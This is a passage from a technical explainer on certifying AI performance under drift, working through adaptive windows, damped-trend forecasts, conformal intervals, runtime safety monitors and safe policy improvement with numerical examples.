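4. Add the largest such bias to the window's own noise allowance, and choose the length with the smallest total.

Suppose an AI grader lets the shop check 1,000 answers a week. The true error rate was 3% for twelve weeks, then jumped to 8% and has stayed there for four weeks. As in the paper's experiments, the table uses $\delta = 0.1$ and leaves out the second part of the noise term. The shop tries only five lengths, to keep the table short. All figures are in percentage points, and the weekly readings are invented.

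| Weeks averaged | Average error rate | Noise allowance | Estimated bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 2.15 | 0 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.48 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4.25 | 0.39 | 2.31 | 2.70 |

The eight-week average differs from the four-week average by 2.5 points. Noise could explain 0.62 + 1.05 = 1.67 points of that difference, which leaves a bias of 0.83 points. The four-week window has the smallest total, so the shop estimates the current rate at 8%. Averaging the full record would have given 4.25%.

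The method found the break here partly because the jump was large. It chooses the four-week window over the eight-week one only if their averages differ by more than 2.1 points, twice the four-week noise allowance. If the rate had risen from 5% to 8%, as it did after the spring sale, the averages would differ by only 1.5 points, so the shop would average eight weeks and report 6.5%. Even with the larger jump, if the method tried every length from 1 to 16 weeks, it would choose a six-week window and estimate 6.3%, because two old weeks don't change the average enough to stand out from the noise.

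### What the theorem guarantees

Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen window $\hat k$ satisfies

$$|\hat\mu_{\hat k} - \mu_t| \le 3\,\min_k\bigl(\text{bias}_k + \widehat{\text{noise}}_k\bigr),$$

where $\widehat{\text{noise}}_k$ is the allowance from step 2. The bias on the right is the true one, so the shop does almost as well as if it had known the drift in advance. After a sudden break, its error is of the same order as if someone had told it the date of the break. Under bounded change, the error is of order $\Delta^{1/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, even though the shop never learns $\Delta$.

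But a factor of three matters a great deal in a certificate. The theorem also requires larger noise allowances than the table uses. For 95% confidence with 16 weeks of data, the four-week allowance rises from 1.05 to 2.17 points. The shop would then choose eight weeks and report 5.5% when the true rate is 8%. That error of 2.5 points is within the theorem's bound of 3 × 2.17 = 6.5 points.

The shop also can't use the smallest total as a margin of error. For the eight-week window, the total would be 1.24 points, about half the actual error of 2.5. The proof shows that the estimated bias is at most twice the true bias, but the estimate can be zero when the true bias is large.

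The theorem assumes that scores lie in a fixed range and that cases are independent, both within a week and across weeks. Right-or-wrong marks always lie in a fixed range, but the dollar cost of a wrong refund might not. Han and colleagues note that the method can be adapted to such scores if very large values are rare enough.

Independence is harder to ensure. In Anthropic's server bug, a user who got one bad answer was likely to get more, so 1,000 answers from 100 customers can carry much less information than 1,000 answers from different customers. The noise allowance would be too small if it treated those answers as independent, and a bad week could look like a lasting change. A stricter reviewer would have a similar effect, so the shop should adjust its scores for changes in marking before comparing windows.

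### How well it works on data

The paper's experiments test a related use of the method, choosing between models. To compare two models, Han and colleagues apply the adaptive window to the difference between the models' losses on the same cases. To choose from a larger set, they run these comparisons as a knockout tournament. They compare this approach with the simpler rule of picking the model with the lowest average loss over a fixed window of the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 periods.

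In the synthetic tests, the candidate models estimated a hidden average over 100 periods. Only two to four cases per period were available for choosing between the models. For the first real dataset, the candidates estimated the weekly share of machine-learning papers about deep learning from 2020 to 2023. For the second, they predicted Dubai apartment prices from 211,432 sales between 2008 and 2023. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better. The rows use different scales, and the figures for paper topics are in thousandths.

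| Data | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant average, low noise | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Constant average, high noise | 1.293 | 4.117 | 2.572 | 1.396 | 1.015 | 0.982 |
| Changing average, low noise | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.539 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| Changing average, high noise | 2.052 | 4.425 | 2.934 | 1.920 | 1.771 | 1.784 |
| Paper topics | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
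| Apartment prices | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window had the lowest error in only one row, but its error was never more than about 1.5 times that of the best fixed window. Every fixed window had at least one row in which its error was more than 2.5 times the best. A shop that knows its assistant is stable would do better with a long fixed window, but one that doesn't know can use the adaptive window to guard against large errors.

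These results are only indirect evidence for certification, because a method can pick the better of two models and still estimate that model's performance inaccurately. Han and colleagues also left out part of the noise term in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, by the same three researchers, provides a more relevant test. It uses an adaptive window to build prediction intervals with a target coverage of 90%. On the Dubai sales, with a price model trained on the latest week, coverage missed the target by 3.4 percentage points on average. The best fixed window, 16 weeks, missed by 3.0 points, the longest window by 4.5, and the latest week alone by 6.3. The adaptive method came close to the best fixed window, but an average miss of 3.4 points is still large for anyone who has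 promised 90% coverage.

### Newer ways to choose

An average always lags behind a steady trend, and an adaptive window can respond only by getting shorter, which makes the estimate noisier. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing a window. They convert the series into wavelet coefficients, which describe its changes over short and long stretches of time. They shrink all the coefficients toward zero, so that the small ones, which are mostly noise, become zero. They then rebuild the series and take its last value as the estimate.

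With the simplest wavelets, this achieves the best possible order of error without needing to know the drift. More flexible wavelets can describe a trend with a few large coefficients, which keeps more of the old data useful. They did better in the paper's numerical tests, but Baby and colleagues don't prove a faster rate for any specific case.

Li, Lyu and Wang's *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) deals with cases that aren't independent. It builds on a rule from Huang and Wang's *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023), which picks the longest window whose estimate is not significantly worse than any shorter window's, judged on the shorter window's data. To decide what counts as significant, Li and colleagues resample the shorter window's data many times, with replacement, and measure how much the estimate varies. For dependent data,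 they resample blocks of consecutive observations to keep neighboring cases together. In their tests, this method often beat fixed windows and the original rule, but not in every setting.

Stock-market data show that shortening the window when conditions become unstable can make predictions worse. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method of Han and colleagues to choose models for predicting the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. Of three fixed windows, the shortest (32 months) worked best in the 1990 recession, a window of 128 months in 2001, and the entire history in the 2008 crisis. A long record may contain an earlier crisis that resembles the current one more closely than last month does. Over the whole period, the adaptive method explained 4.9% of the variation in returns, compared with 4.3%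 for the best fixed window.

### From the present to a future date

Capponi and colleagues choose a model for the coming month using data through the month before. Their error bound therefore includes the change between the past months and the coming month, which can't be measured by comparing past windows. They also prove that if past conditions may differ from the coming month's by a given amount, every method has a worst-case error at least proportional to that amount.

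The adaptive window thus estimates performance now, and the shop needs a further assumption to reach a later date. Suppose that it checks 100 answers a week, finds an average error rate of 5% over the last three weeks, and assumes that the true rate moves by at most 0.2 points a week. The standard error is 1.26 points and the bias at most 0.4, so the upper 95% limit for the current rate is

$$5 + 0.4 + 1.645 \times 1.26 \approx 7.5\%.$$

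The underlying error rate can rise by up to 0.2 points with each further week. The limit stays below 8% for two weeks and reaches 10.1% after thirteen, so the shop can't promise an underlying error rate below 8% for three months. The adaptive method lets the shop choose a window without knowing $\Delta$, but this forecast still requires a value of $\Delta$ or another assumption, such as a continuing trend.

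## Projecting a trend with a prediction interval

If the shop's assistant is getting steadily worse, the shop can assume the decline will continue. It then has to estimate how steep the decline is, how long it will last and how wrong the forecast could be. Business forecasters often do this with Holt's damped trend method, which Fujimoto and colleagues recommend for AI agents.

### Level, trend and damping

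The method keeps two running estimates. The level, $\ell_t$, is where performance stands in week $t$ after some of the noise has been smoothed away. The trend, $b_t$, is how much the level changes per week. Before the reading $y_t$ arrives, the method expects it to be $\ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1}$. The surprise is the difference between the two:

$$e_t = y_t - (\ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1}).$$

The method then moves both estimates by a part of the surprise:

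$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \phi b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad b_t = \phi b_{t-1} + \alpha\beta^* e_t.$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the level moves toward the new reading, and $\beta^*$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that adjustment carries over into the trend. The damping parameter $\phi$ shrinks the trend a little every week. The forecast for $h$ weeks ahead is

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t.$$

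With $\phi = 1$ the forecast is a straight line. With a smaller value, each week adds less than the one before, and the forecast levels off at $\ell_t + b_t\,\phi/(1-\phi)$. The textbook chapter *7.2 Trend methods* recommends values between 0.8 and 0.98, because smaller values damp the trend very strongly and larger ones hardly differ from no damping.

*Damped trend Modelling* interprets $\phi$ as the probability that the current trend continues for another step. If it doesn't, a new and unrelated trend begins. With $\phi = 0.9$, a trend would last ten weeks on average.

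*Why the damped trend works* points out that the historical average is a special case of the same method, with all three parameters set to zero. A team with a long record can estimate the parameters from its data, but a few weeks of readings give little evidence of how long trends usually last.

### A falling rate and a fixed floor

Suppose the shop's new metric is the safe-response rate, the share of answers that include any safety warning the product requires. The shop wants to promise that this rate will be at least 96% every week. Over ten weeks, the readings fall evenly from 98.0% to 96.2%, or 0.2 percentage points a week.

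The historical average of 97.1% passes, and so does its 95% confidence interval, 96.7% to 97.5%. A prediction interval around the average, 95.7% to 98.5%, extends just below the floor. None of these figures depends on the order of the readings, as was also true for the three agents that had the same average.

For the trend forecast, take the level after week 10 to be the latest reading, 96.2%, the trend to be −0.2 and the damping to be 0.9. Four weeks ahead, the forecast is

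$$96.2 - 0.2 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) \approx 95.6\%,$$

which fails. The forecast is already below 96% two weeks ahead. It levels off at 94.4%, whereas a straight line would reach 85.8% after a year.

The damping of 0.9 is a judgment here, since fitting the method to ten readings on a perfect line would give almost no damping. The four-week forecast would then be lower, at about 95.4%, but the conclusion wouldn't change.

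### Adding the interval

Holt's equations produce a single number for each future week. OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* explains that an interval also requires a statistical model of the errors. The usual model assumes that the one-week-ahead errors are independent and normally distributed with a constant standard deviation, $\sigma$.

An error in one week also affects the forecasts for later weeks. If a reading comes in 1 point above its forecast, the method raises the level by $\alpha$ and the trend by $\alpha\beta^*$, so its forecast for $j$ weeks later rises by

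$$c_j = \alpha\bigl(1 + \beta^*(\phi + \dots + \phi^j)\bigr).$$

When the shop forecasts $h$ weeks ahead, it doesn't yet know any of the surprises on the way. Their variances add up:

$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\bigl(1 + c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_{h-1}^2\bigr).$$

SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* gives this sum for an undamped trend, and *7.7 Forecasting with ETS models* gives an equivalent formula for a damped one. The 1 stands for the noise in the future reading itself. The other terms widen the interval as the horizon grows, and they are larger when the method reacts strongly to new data.

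Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta^* = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ points. This $\sigma$ is optimistic, since sampling noise alone would be about 0.2 points if an AI grader checked 10,000 answers a week.

| Weeks ahead | Forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 95.6% to 96.4% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 95.4% to 96.3% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 95.0% to 96.2% |
| 12 | 94.9% | 93.7% to 96.2% |

The shop can promise a floor only if the lower end of the interval stays above it. Here the lower end is below 96% even for next week. The model gives a chance of about 9% that the reading four weeks ahead will be 96% or higher, which is too low to certify the assistant.

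With these weights, the method would also make the even decline look gentler. Its estimates would eventually settle at a level slightly above the latest reading and a trend of −0.14, giving a four-week forecast of about 95.8%, which still fails.

The shop can directly measure one part of $\sigma$, the noise that Kaplan attributes to the model's varying answers and the AI judge's mistakes. It grades two separate samples from each week and takes the difference between their scores. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, is the noise in one reading, so any estimate of $\sigma$ below that is too low.

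### When the trend ends

Now suppose the decline came from a faulty product database, and the shop repairs it after week 10. The safe-response rate returns to 97.4% and stays there. The historical average of 97.1% is off by only 0.3 points, while the four-week trend forecast is off by 1.8 points and the true value lies far above the top of its prediction interval.

The ten readings are the same in both stories, so only someone who knew about the database could have told the stories apart in week 10. But the trend forecast corrects itself quickly once new data arrive. After a single reading of 97.4%, the level rises to 96.7% and the trend shrinks to −0.04, so the forecast for week 14 becomes 96.6%, which passes.

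Trends often fade in other fields, too. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared damped and straight-line versions of Holt's method on 1,001 series of sales, economic and population figures. They held back the last 6 to 18 observations of each series and forecast them from the rest. One step ahead, the mean error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% without. Eighteen steps ahead, it was 21.7% with damping and 24.8% without, a difference due mainly to the straight lines' tendency to overshoot.

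The gain is smaller for a typical series. The median errors were close for the first six steps, and over all horizons they were 8.4% and 8.8%. In a subset of 111 series, the method damped only about 20% of the yearly series but more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly ones, whose trends were more erratic. Weekly readings of an AI system may well be erratic too, but one can't tell from sales figures how long a decline in a chatbot's performance will last.

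### A crash test for trained agents

Fujimoto and colleagues brought this kind of forecasting to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their protocol, presented at a 2023 workshop on regulatable machine learning, is modeled on car crash tests and safety ratings. It has two branches, depending on whether the tester controls when conditions change.

A tester who does control the change runs the trained agent for a while and then introduces it, for example by distorting the images the agent sees. A comparison group runs without the distortion. The effect of the change is the difference-in-differences:

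$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{changed}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}.$$

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that would have happened anyway. In a simulator without randomness, an agent with the same random seed repeats the same actions, so the two groups are identical before the change and the effect is the gap between them afterward. The protocol ranks agents by the total reward they gain or lose over the rest of the test.

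A company with a deployed agent usually can't choose when conditions change. For this situation, the protocol fits Holt's damped trend to the agent's returns and projects it 100 episodes ahead with a 99% prediction interval. One agent is significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and the two intervals don't overlap. Fujimoto and colleagues chose 99% because they expected 95% intervals to be too narrow.

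### Attacks in Atari games and swaps on a power grid

The researchers tested both branches on nine Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They took ready-made agents trained with two common algorithms, A2C and PPO, and attacked them by changing the game's image in the way most likely to mislead the agent's network. The parameter $\epsilon$ controlled the strength of the attack.

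In the controlled tests, each agent played 100 games and the attack began halfway through. Performance generally fell as the attacks got stronger, and it dropped markedly from $\epsilon = 0.5$ upward. PPO agents usually did as badly as A2C agents or worse, and they did much worse in Qbert and Space Invaders under the strongest attacks. In Asteroids and Road Runner, the attacks didn't reduce the A2C agent's cumulative returns.

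When the attacks came at random moments, PPO instead had higher forecasts than A2C, though their intervals were clearly separate only in Pong. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO agents recover between attacks, which fits with PPO's higher published scores in every game when there are no attacks.

A buyer could therefore pick either algorithm, depending on which branch of the protocol they relied on. This is partly because the controlled branch measures each agent's loss from its own normal level. An agent that falls from 100 to 60 loses more than one that falls from 50 to 40, but it still performs better after the attack. Supporting a claim about a minimum level requires the score under attack as well as the loss.

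The power-grid experiment used PowerGridworld, a simulator in which five PPO agents had to coordinate to keep a shared voltage within limits. The researchers replaced some of them with agents from another group that had scored about as well. Replacing one or two made little difference to performance, but replacing three reduced it dramatically. Replacing just one with an untrained agent reduced it even more.

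This is probably the more useful of the two experiments for certification, because companies often replace one part of a system with another that has passed its own tests. Here, three competent replacements still ruined the group's performance. The experiment used only one simulated task, so the point at which replacements become harmful could be quite different elsewhere.

### Weak points in the protocol

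The Atari plots show forecasts of a rolling mean over 25 episodes, which is much steadier than the return from one episode. Suppose an agent's returns vary independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Each new episode adds one return to the rolling mean and drops another, so the change in the mean has a standard deviation of only $10\sqrt{2}/25 \approx 0.57$. A 99% interval for the next rolling mean, based on the size of these changes, would therefore be the latest rolling mean ±1.5 or so. The next single return would fall in that interval only about 11% of the time.

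The interval describes an average over 25 episodes, so it can support a claim about that average but not a claim that no single run will end badly. Each return in the study is also an average over ten random seeds, while a customer usually gets one agent.

Comparing intervals by overlap can create the opposite problem by hiding real differences. Suppose two agents have forecasts of 100 and 80, each with an independent error of standard deviation 5. Their 99% intervals overlap, running from 87 to 113 and from 67 to 93. But the difference between the agents has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{2} \approx 7.1$, so its 99% interval runs from 2 to 38 and excludes zero. For two equally uncertain forecasts, requiring that the 99% intervals not overlap amounts to testing the difference at a significance level of about 0.0003 instead of 0.01. The overlaps outside Pong are therefore weak evidence that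 A2C and PPO would perform equally well.

The random attacks are a bigger concern. Each image had the same chance of an attack throughout a test, so on average conditions never got better or worse. The best forecast is then a flat line at the historical average, and any trend that Holt's method finds is noise. The study's main argument for forecasting is its illustration of agents that decline steadily, but the Atari forecasts don't test the method under such a decline.

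Fujimoto and colleagues also do not report how their forecasts compared with the returns that followed, although they could easily have let the agents play another 100 episodes. So the experiments show how to draw the intervals but provide no evidence that a 99% interval contains 99% of later results.

### Why intervals are usually too narrow

Forecasters in other fields have made that comparison many times, and the results are poor. In *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (2002), Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues tested a family of methods that includes Holt's on data from the M-competitions, a series of public forecasting contests. Hyndman later reported in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on his blog Hyndsight, that the 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of outcomes. Outcomes therefore fell outside the intervals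 roughly three to six times as often as they should have.

Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast:

- the random error in each reading
- the estimated parameters
- the choice of model
- whether the process that produced the data will continue

Standard intervals generally allow only for the random error. The formula for $\sigma_h$ above does the same, since it treats the level, trend, damping and weights as known. A shop with only ten readings would have to estimate all of these, as well as $\sigma$, from those readings.

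The effect of an uncertain trend is easy to calculate for a simpler model, a random walk with a constant average weekly change. If the shop knew that average, the standard deviation of its forecast $h$ weeks ahead would be $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. *3.5 Prediction intervals* gives $\sigma\sqrt{h(1 + h/T)}$ when the shop has to estimate the average from $T$ weeks of data. With $T = 10$, the second formula makes the interval 18% wider four weeks ahead and 48% wider twelve weeks ahead.

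A good fit to past data does not reveal this problem. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined the same 1,001 series as Gardner and McKenzie. About the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals in the data used to fit the models. Among later observations, the share was much higher than expected for most series, horizons and methods.

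Fujimoto and colleagues use a nominal 99% interval, which is 31% wider than a nominal 95% one. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the extra width would raise actual coverage from 87% to about 95% at the top of Hyndman's range, but only from 71% to about 84% at the bottom. A nominal 99% interval may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a true 95% interval, but not for a true 99% one.

University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that the two most accurate methods in the fourth competition, M4, also produced well-calibrated 95% intervals. The organizers knew of no earlier method that had done so. But M4 provided a very large collection of time series to learn from, while a company with a new AI product may have only one short series.

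### Testing forecasts on past data

A company can check its forecasts with a backtest. It goes back to an earlier week, hides all later data, makes the forecast it would have made then and compares it with what happened. It then moves forward a week and repeats this. The company has to make every choice, including the damping, using only the data available at the time, or its forecasts will look more accurate in the backtest than they are in practice.

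The backtest should include simple baselines, such as the historical average and the latest reading. The latest reading plays the same role as the previous-rate baseline used by Williams and colleagues, who could not show that deployment simulation beat it overall. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) also argue in *Forecasting in social settings* that simple methods tend to lose less accuracy than complex ones when the process behind the data changes.

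The table shows a backtest of four-week forecasts for the shop, including the recovery after week 10. Each forecast uses the latest reading as the level, −0.2 as the trend and 0.9 as the damping.

| Forecast made in | For week | Actual rate | Error of average | Error of latest reading | Error of damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 5 | 9 | 96.4% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Week 6 | 10 | 96.2% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
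| Week 7 | 11 | 97.4% | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Week 8 | 12 | 97.4% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Week 9 | 13 | 97.4% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Week 10 | 14 | 97.4% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The mean error is 0.5 points for the average, 0.9 for the latest reading and 1.1 for the damped trend. A backtest that stopped at week 10 would have ranked them in the opposite order. The last four rows all reflect a single event, the database repair, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence for the average. The shop would need a record with several declines and recoveries to learn which method suits its assistant.

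The direction of the errors also matters. During the decline, the average was too high by more than a point, which could lead the shop to promise a floor it would miss. After the repair, the trend forecast was too low, so the shop would have withheld a promise it could have kept. If breaking a promise does much more harm than withholding one, the shop might reasonably prefer the trend despite its larger mean error.

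A backtest can also measure coverage, by counting how often the actual rate fell inside the interval. This takes more data than most companies have. With 20 independent forecasts and a true coverage of 95%, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 5 points. If the true coverage were only 80%, there would still be a 7% chance that at least 19 of the 20 intervals contained the outcome. Four-week forecasts from consecutive weeks overlap, so 20 independent ones take about 80 weeks, and the company may replace the model several times in that period.

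Pooling can help. A company that runs the same kind of assistant for 30 customers could count the hits across all of them, as the M-competitions do across series. But if the customers share one underlying model, a single bad update would produce 30 misses at once, so the 30 customers provide fewer than 30 independent tests.

### Widening the interval after a miss

A forecaster can set the width from past errors instead of a formula for $\sigma_h$, which is the idea behind conformal inference. To build a 95% interval, the shop sorts the sizes of its past forecast errors and makes the interval wide enough to have contained 95% of them. The standard version needs at least 19 past errors to give a finite 95% interval, and at least 99 for a 99% interval. It also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which may not hold under drift.

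Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to deal with drift. The method widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Let $m$ be the miss rate the shop promises, here 5%, and let $m_t$ be the miss rate it uses to choose the width in week $t$. After each outcome, it updates

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \gamma\,(m - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the actual rate fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method reacts.

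With $\gamma = 0.05$ and a starting value of 5%, one miss lowers $m_t$ to $0.05 - 0.0475 = 0.0025$, so the next interval is set for 99.75% coverage. Unless the shop has recorded hundreds of past errors, that interval must be at least as wide as the largest error recorded. Each hit then raises $m_t$ by 0.0025, so it returns to 5% after 19 hits, and 19 hits out of 20 is the promised 95% coverage.

If $m_t$ falls to zero or below, the method outputs the entire range from 0% to 100%, which can't miss. This limits the number of misses however the data drift. Adding up the updates over $T$ weeks gives

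$$\text{average miss rate} - m = \frac{m_1 - m_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

Since $m_{T+1}$ cannot fall below $-\gamma$, the average miss rate over a year can exceed 5% by at most $(0.05 + 0.05)/(0.05 \times 52)$, or about 3.8 percentage points. This means at most four misses in 52 weeks, however performance changes.

After two misses in a row, $m_t$ falls to −0.045, and the interval runs from 0% to 100% for the next 19 weeks. Those 19 weeks count as hits toward the coverage, even though intervals that wide are useless to the shop. A smaller $\gamma$ makes such stretches less likely but loosens the guarantee, so the method works better for outcomes that arrive every hour than for weekly readings. Anyone reporting the method's coverage should also report the average width of its intervals.

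The method also widens the interval only after a forecast misses, so it can't prevent that miss. When the shop repairs its database, the four-week trend forecast for week 11 misses, but by then the shop has already issued the forecasts for weeks 12, 13 and 14 at the old width. Widening the interval also doesn't change a three-month promise the shop made at the start. A fixed claim like that still depends on an assumption about change over its whole horizon, so adaptive intervals are better suited to claims that the shop renews regularly.

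More recent work adjusts the forecast itself. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) leaves an existing forecasting model unchanged and adds a small component that corrects its output. A learned gate controls the correction, and when the gate closes, the system outputs the original forecast. The system makes each prediction before the outcome is available, then uses the outcome to improve the next one.

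A bound on the expected error guides these corrections. It combines the error on earlier data, a measure of how far recent data differ from them and a penalty for complicated corrections. Unlike older bounds of this type, it allows the observations to depend on one another. The corrections improved accuracy and stability under drift in tests with several kinds of forecasting model, including ones based on language models. A bound on expected error doesn't directly give the chance that performance will fall below a floor, so the shop would need another step to use it in a certificate.

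### Forecasting safety moments ahead

Forecasts are easier to use when the horizon is short and outcomes arrive quickly. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, forecast whether an autonomous vehicle is about to break a safety rule. They studied a simulated aircraft that steers itself along the runway's center line while taxiing and a simulated car that keeps itself in its lane.

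In the aircraft case, a neural network estimates the distance to the center line from camera images, and the aircraft must stay within 5 meters of it. The safety metric at time $t$ is

$$y_t = |\text{actual distance from the center line}| - 5,$$

so the aircraft breaks the rule as soon as $y_t$ reaches zero. A second model, the safety monitor, forecasts this metric for the next several time steps. It uses the metric's recent values, the recent outputs of the neural network and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. It doesn't need access to the network's internal workings, which a company that buys the network from a supplier often lacks.

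The monitor predicts a full probability distribution and bases its warnings on the unfavorable end. For instance, its middle forecast might put the aircraft 4.5 meters from the center line while the 95th percentile is 5.3 meters. If the warning threshold lies between these distances, using the 95th percentile would trigger a warning that the middle forecast would not, and the aircraft could stop or switch to a simpler, more trustworthy controller.

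Sharifi and colleagues compared four deep-learning forecasters, using more than 7,500 hours of GPU time. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network that combines fixed conditions with changing measurements, predicted imminent violations most accurately. It did best when the forecast horizon equaled the minimum time needed to react, and it was fast and small enough to be practical. The researchers concluded that this kind of forecasting is effective for safety monitoring.

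A simulator can produce many runs with known outcomes, including violations, so a forecaster can learn far more here than the shop can from ten weekly readings. That advantage depends on the simulator resembling the real runway. If a new camera or unfamiliar weather changes the errors the network makes, the monitor's forecasts can become unreliable along with the network's estimates.

Because of its short horizon, the monitor can help prevent a violation in the next few moments, but it doesn't predict how often the aircraft will get into danger over the next three months. To predict the rate of violations over that period, an operator would need the expected number of dangerous situations, the share in which the monitor warns in time and the chance that the fallback works. Suppose the aircraft would leave its corridor once in 1,000 runs without a monitor, and the monitor and fallback together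 prevent 90% of these cases, lowering the rate to one in 10,000. If a change in conditions tripled the number of dangerous situations and lowered the share prevented to 70%, the rate would rise to nine in 10,000, almost as high as it was without the monitor before the change.

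## Approving a change on its forecast performance

A company that wants to change its system has to forecast the performance of both the old version and the new one, because drift affects both. Suppose the shop's assistant settles each complaint with either a voucher or a refund. Its current rule, which the shop trusts, offers a voucher 80% of the time and a refund 20% of the time. An engineer proposes offering each half the time. Each of these rules is a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation.

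Chandak and colleagues would replace a trusted policy only if the new one will, with high confidence, do at least as well on a future date. Let $\rho(\pi, i)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in episode $i$. If the last finished episode is $k$ and the horizon is $\delta$ episodes, the approval procedure has to satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl(\rho(\pi_{\text{chosen}}, k+\delta) \ge \rho(\pi_{\text{old}}, k+\delta)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

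For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05. The 95% covers all decisions, including decisions to keep the old policy, so a procedure that never approves a change meets the condition. If a procedure approves one change in five, up to a quarter of the approved changes could make things worse, since 5% of all decisions is a quarter of 20%.

### Why a slowly changing environment isn't enough

Some limit on change is necessary, and the natural one is that the environment changes only a little between episodes. Chandak and colleagues calculated how much this tells us about performance. In their model, each step's reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. Between one episode and the next, the probabilities of what follows an action change by at most $\epsilon_P$ in total, and the expected reward by at most $\epsilon_R$.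 The expected return of any policy then moves by at most

$$L = \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

per episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and both changes limited to 0.001, this gives $0.1 + 9.9 = 10$. Returns can only lie between −100 and 100, because $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. After 20 episodes, the bound allows a policy to go from the best possible return to the worst.

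The second term is so large because a small change in what follows an action can have lasting consequences. To show that the bound is tight, Chandak and colleagues use an example with $\gamma = 0$, which removes that term. But the bound is also nearly exact in a case with $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100. In the next episode, each step carries a 0.05% chance of falling into a state that pays −1 forever. The probabilities change by only 0.001 in total, but the expected return drops by 9.4.

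Chandak and colleagues therefore constrain performance itself, assuming that it follows a smooth trend for each policy. This seems plausible for a patient's response to a treatment or a robot with an aging battery, even when nobody can model the underlying changes.

### Estimating how the new policy would have done

Their algorithm, SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings), needs a performance record for the new policy, which the shop has never used. SPIN reconstructs one from the old policy's logs using importance sampling, which gives more weight to the actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one.

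The engineer's policy offers refunds 50% of the time instead of 20%, so each logged refund counts $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ times. Each voucher counts $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ times. If refunds satisfied 90% of customers last week and vouchers satisfied 60%, the weighted average is

$$0.2 \times 2.5 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 0.625 \times 60\% = 75\%,$$

compared with 66% under the current policy. Repeating this for every past week gives a series of estimates for a policy that nobody has tried.

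When an episode contains several decisions, the weights multiply. For a policy $\pi$ and the policy $\beta_i$ that was in use at the time, the estimate for episode $i$ is

$$\hat\rho(\pi, i) = \sum_t \left(\prod_{l=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(A^l \mid S^l)}{\beta_i(A^l \mid S^l)}\right)\gamma^t R^t,$$

where $S^l$, $A^l$ and $R^l$ are the situation, action and reward at step $l$. The shop has to know the probability of each logged action, and the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new one might take. If the assistant had never offered a refund, its logs couldn't show how customers react to one.

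Multiplying weights also makes the estimates noisy. A conversation with ten such decisions that all went to refunds would get a weight of about 9,500. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 logged conversations of ten decisions each provide only about as much information as a dozen conversations held under the new policy. The method therefore works much better for choices from a short menu than for the wording of a reply, which involves hundreds of choices. Developers testing a new language model can avoid the reweighting by replaying old conversations, as OpenAI does.

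### Getting a range from one record

SPIN fits a curve to the estimates and extends it to the future date. It also needs a range around that forecast, but history has produced only one record. The wild bootstrap creates alternative versions of it:

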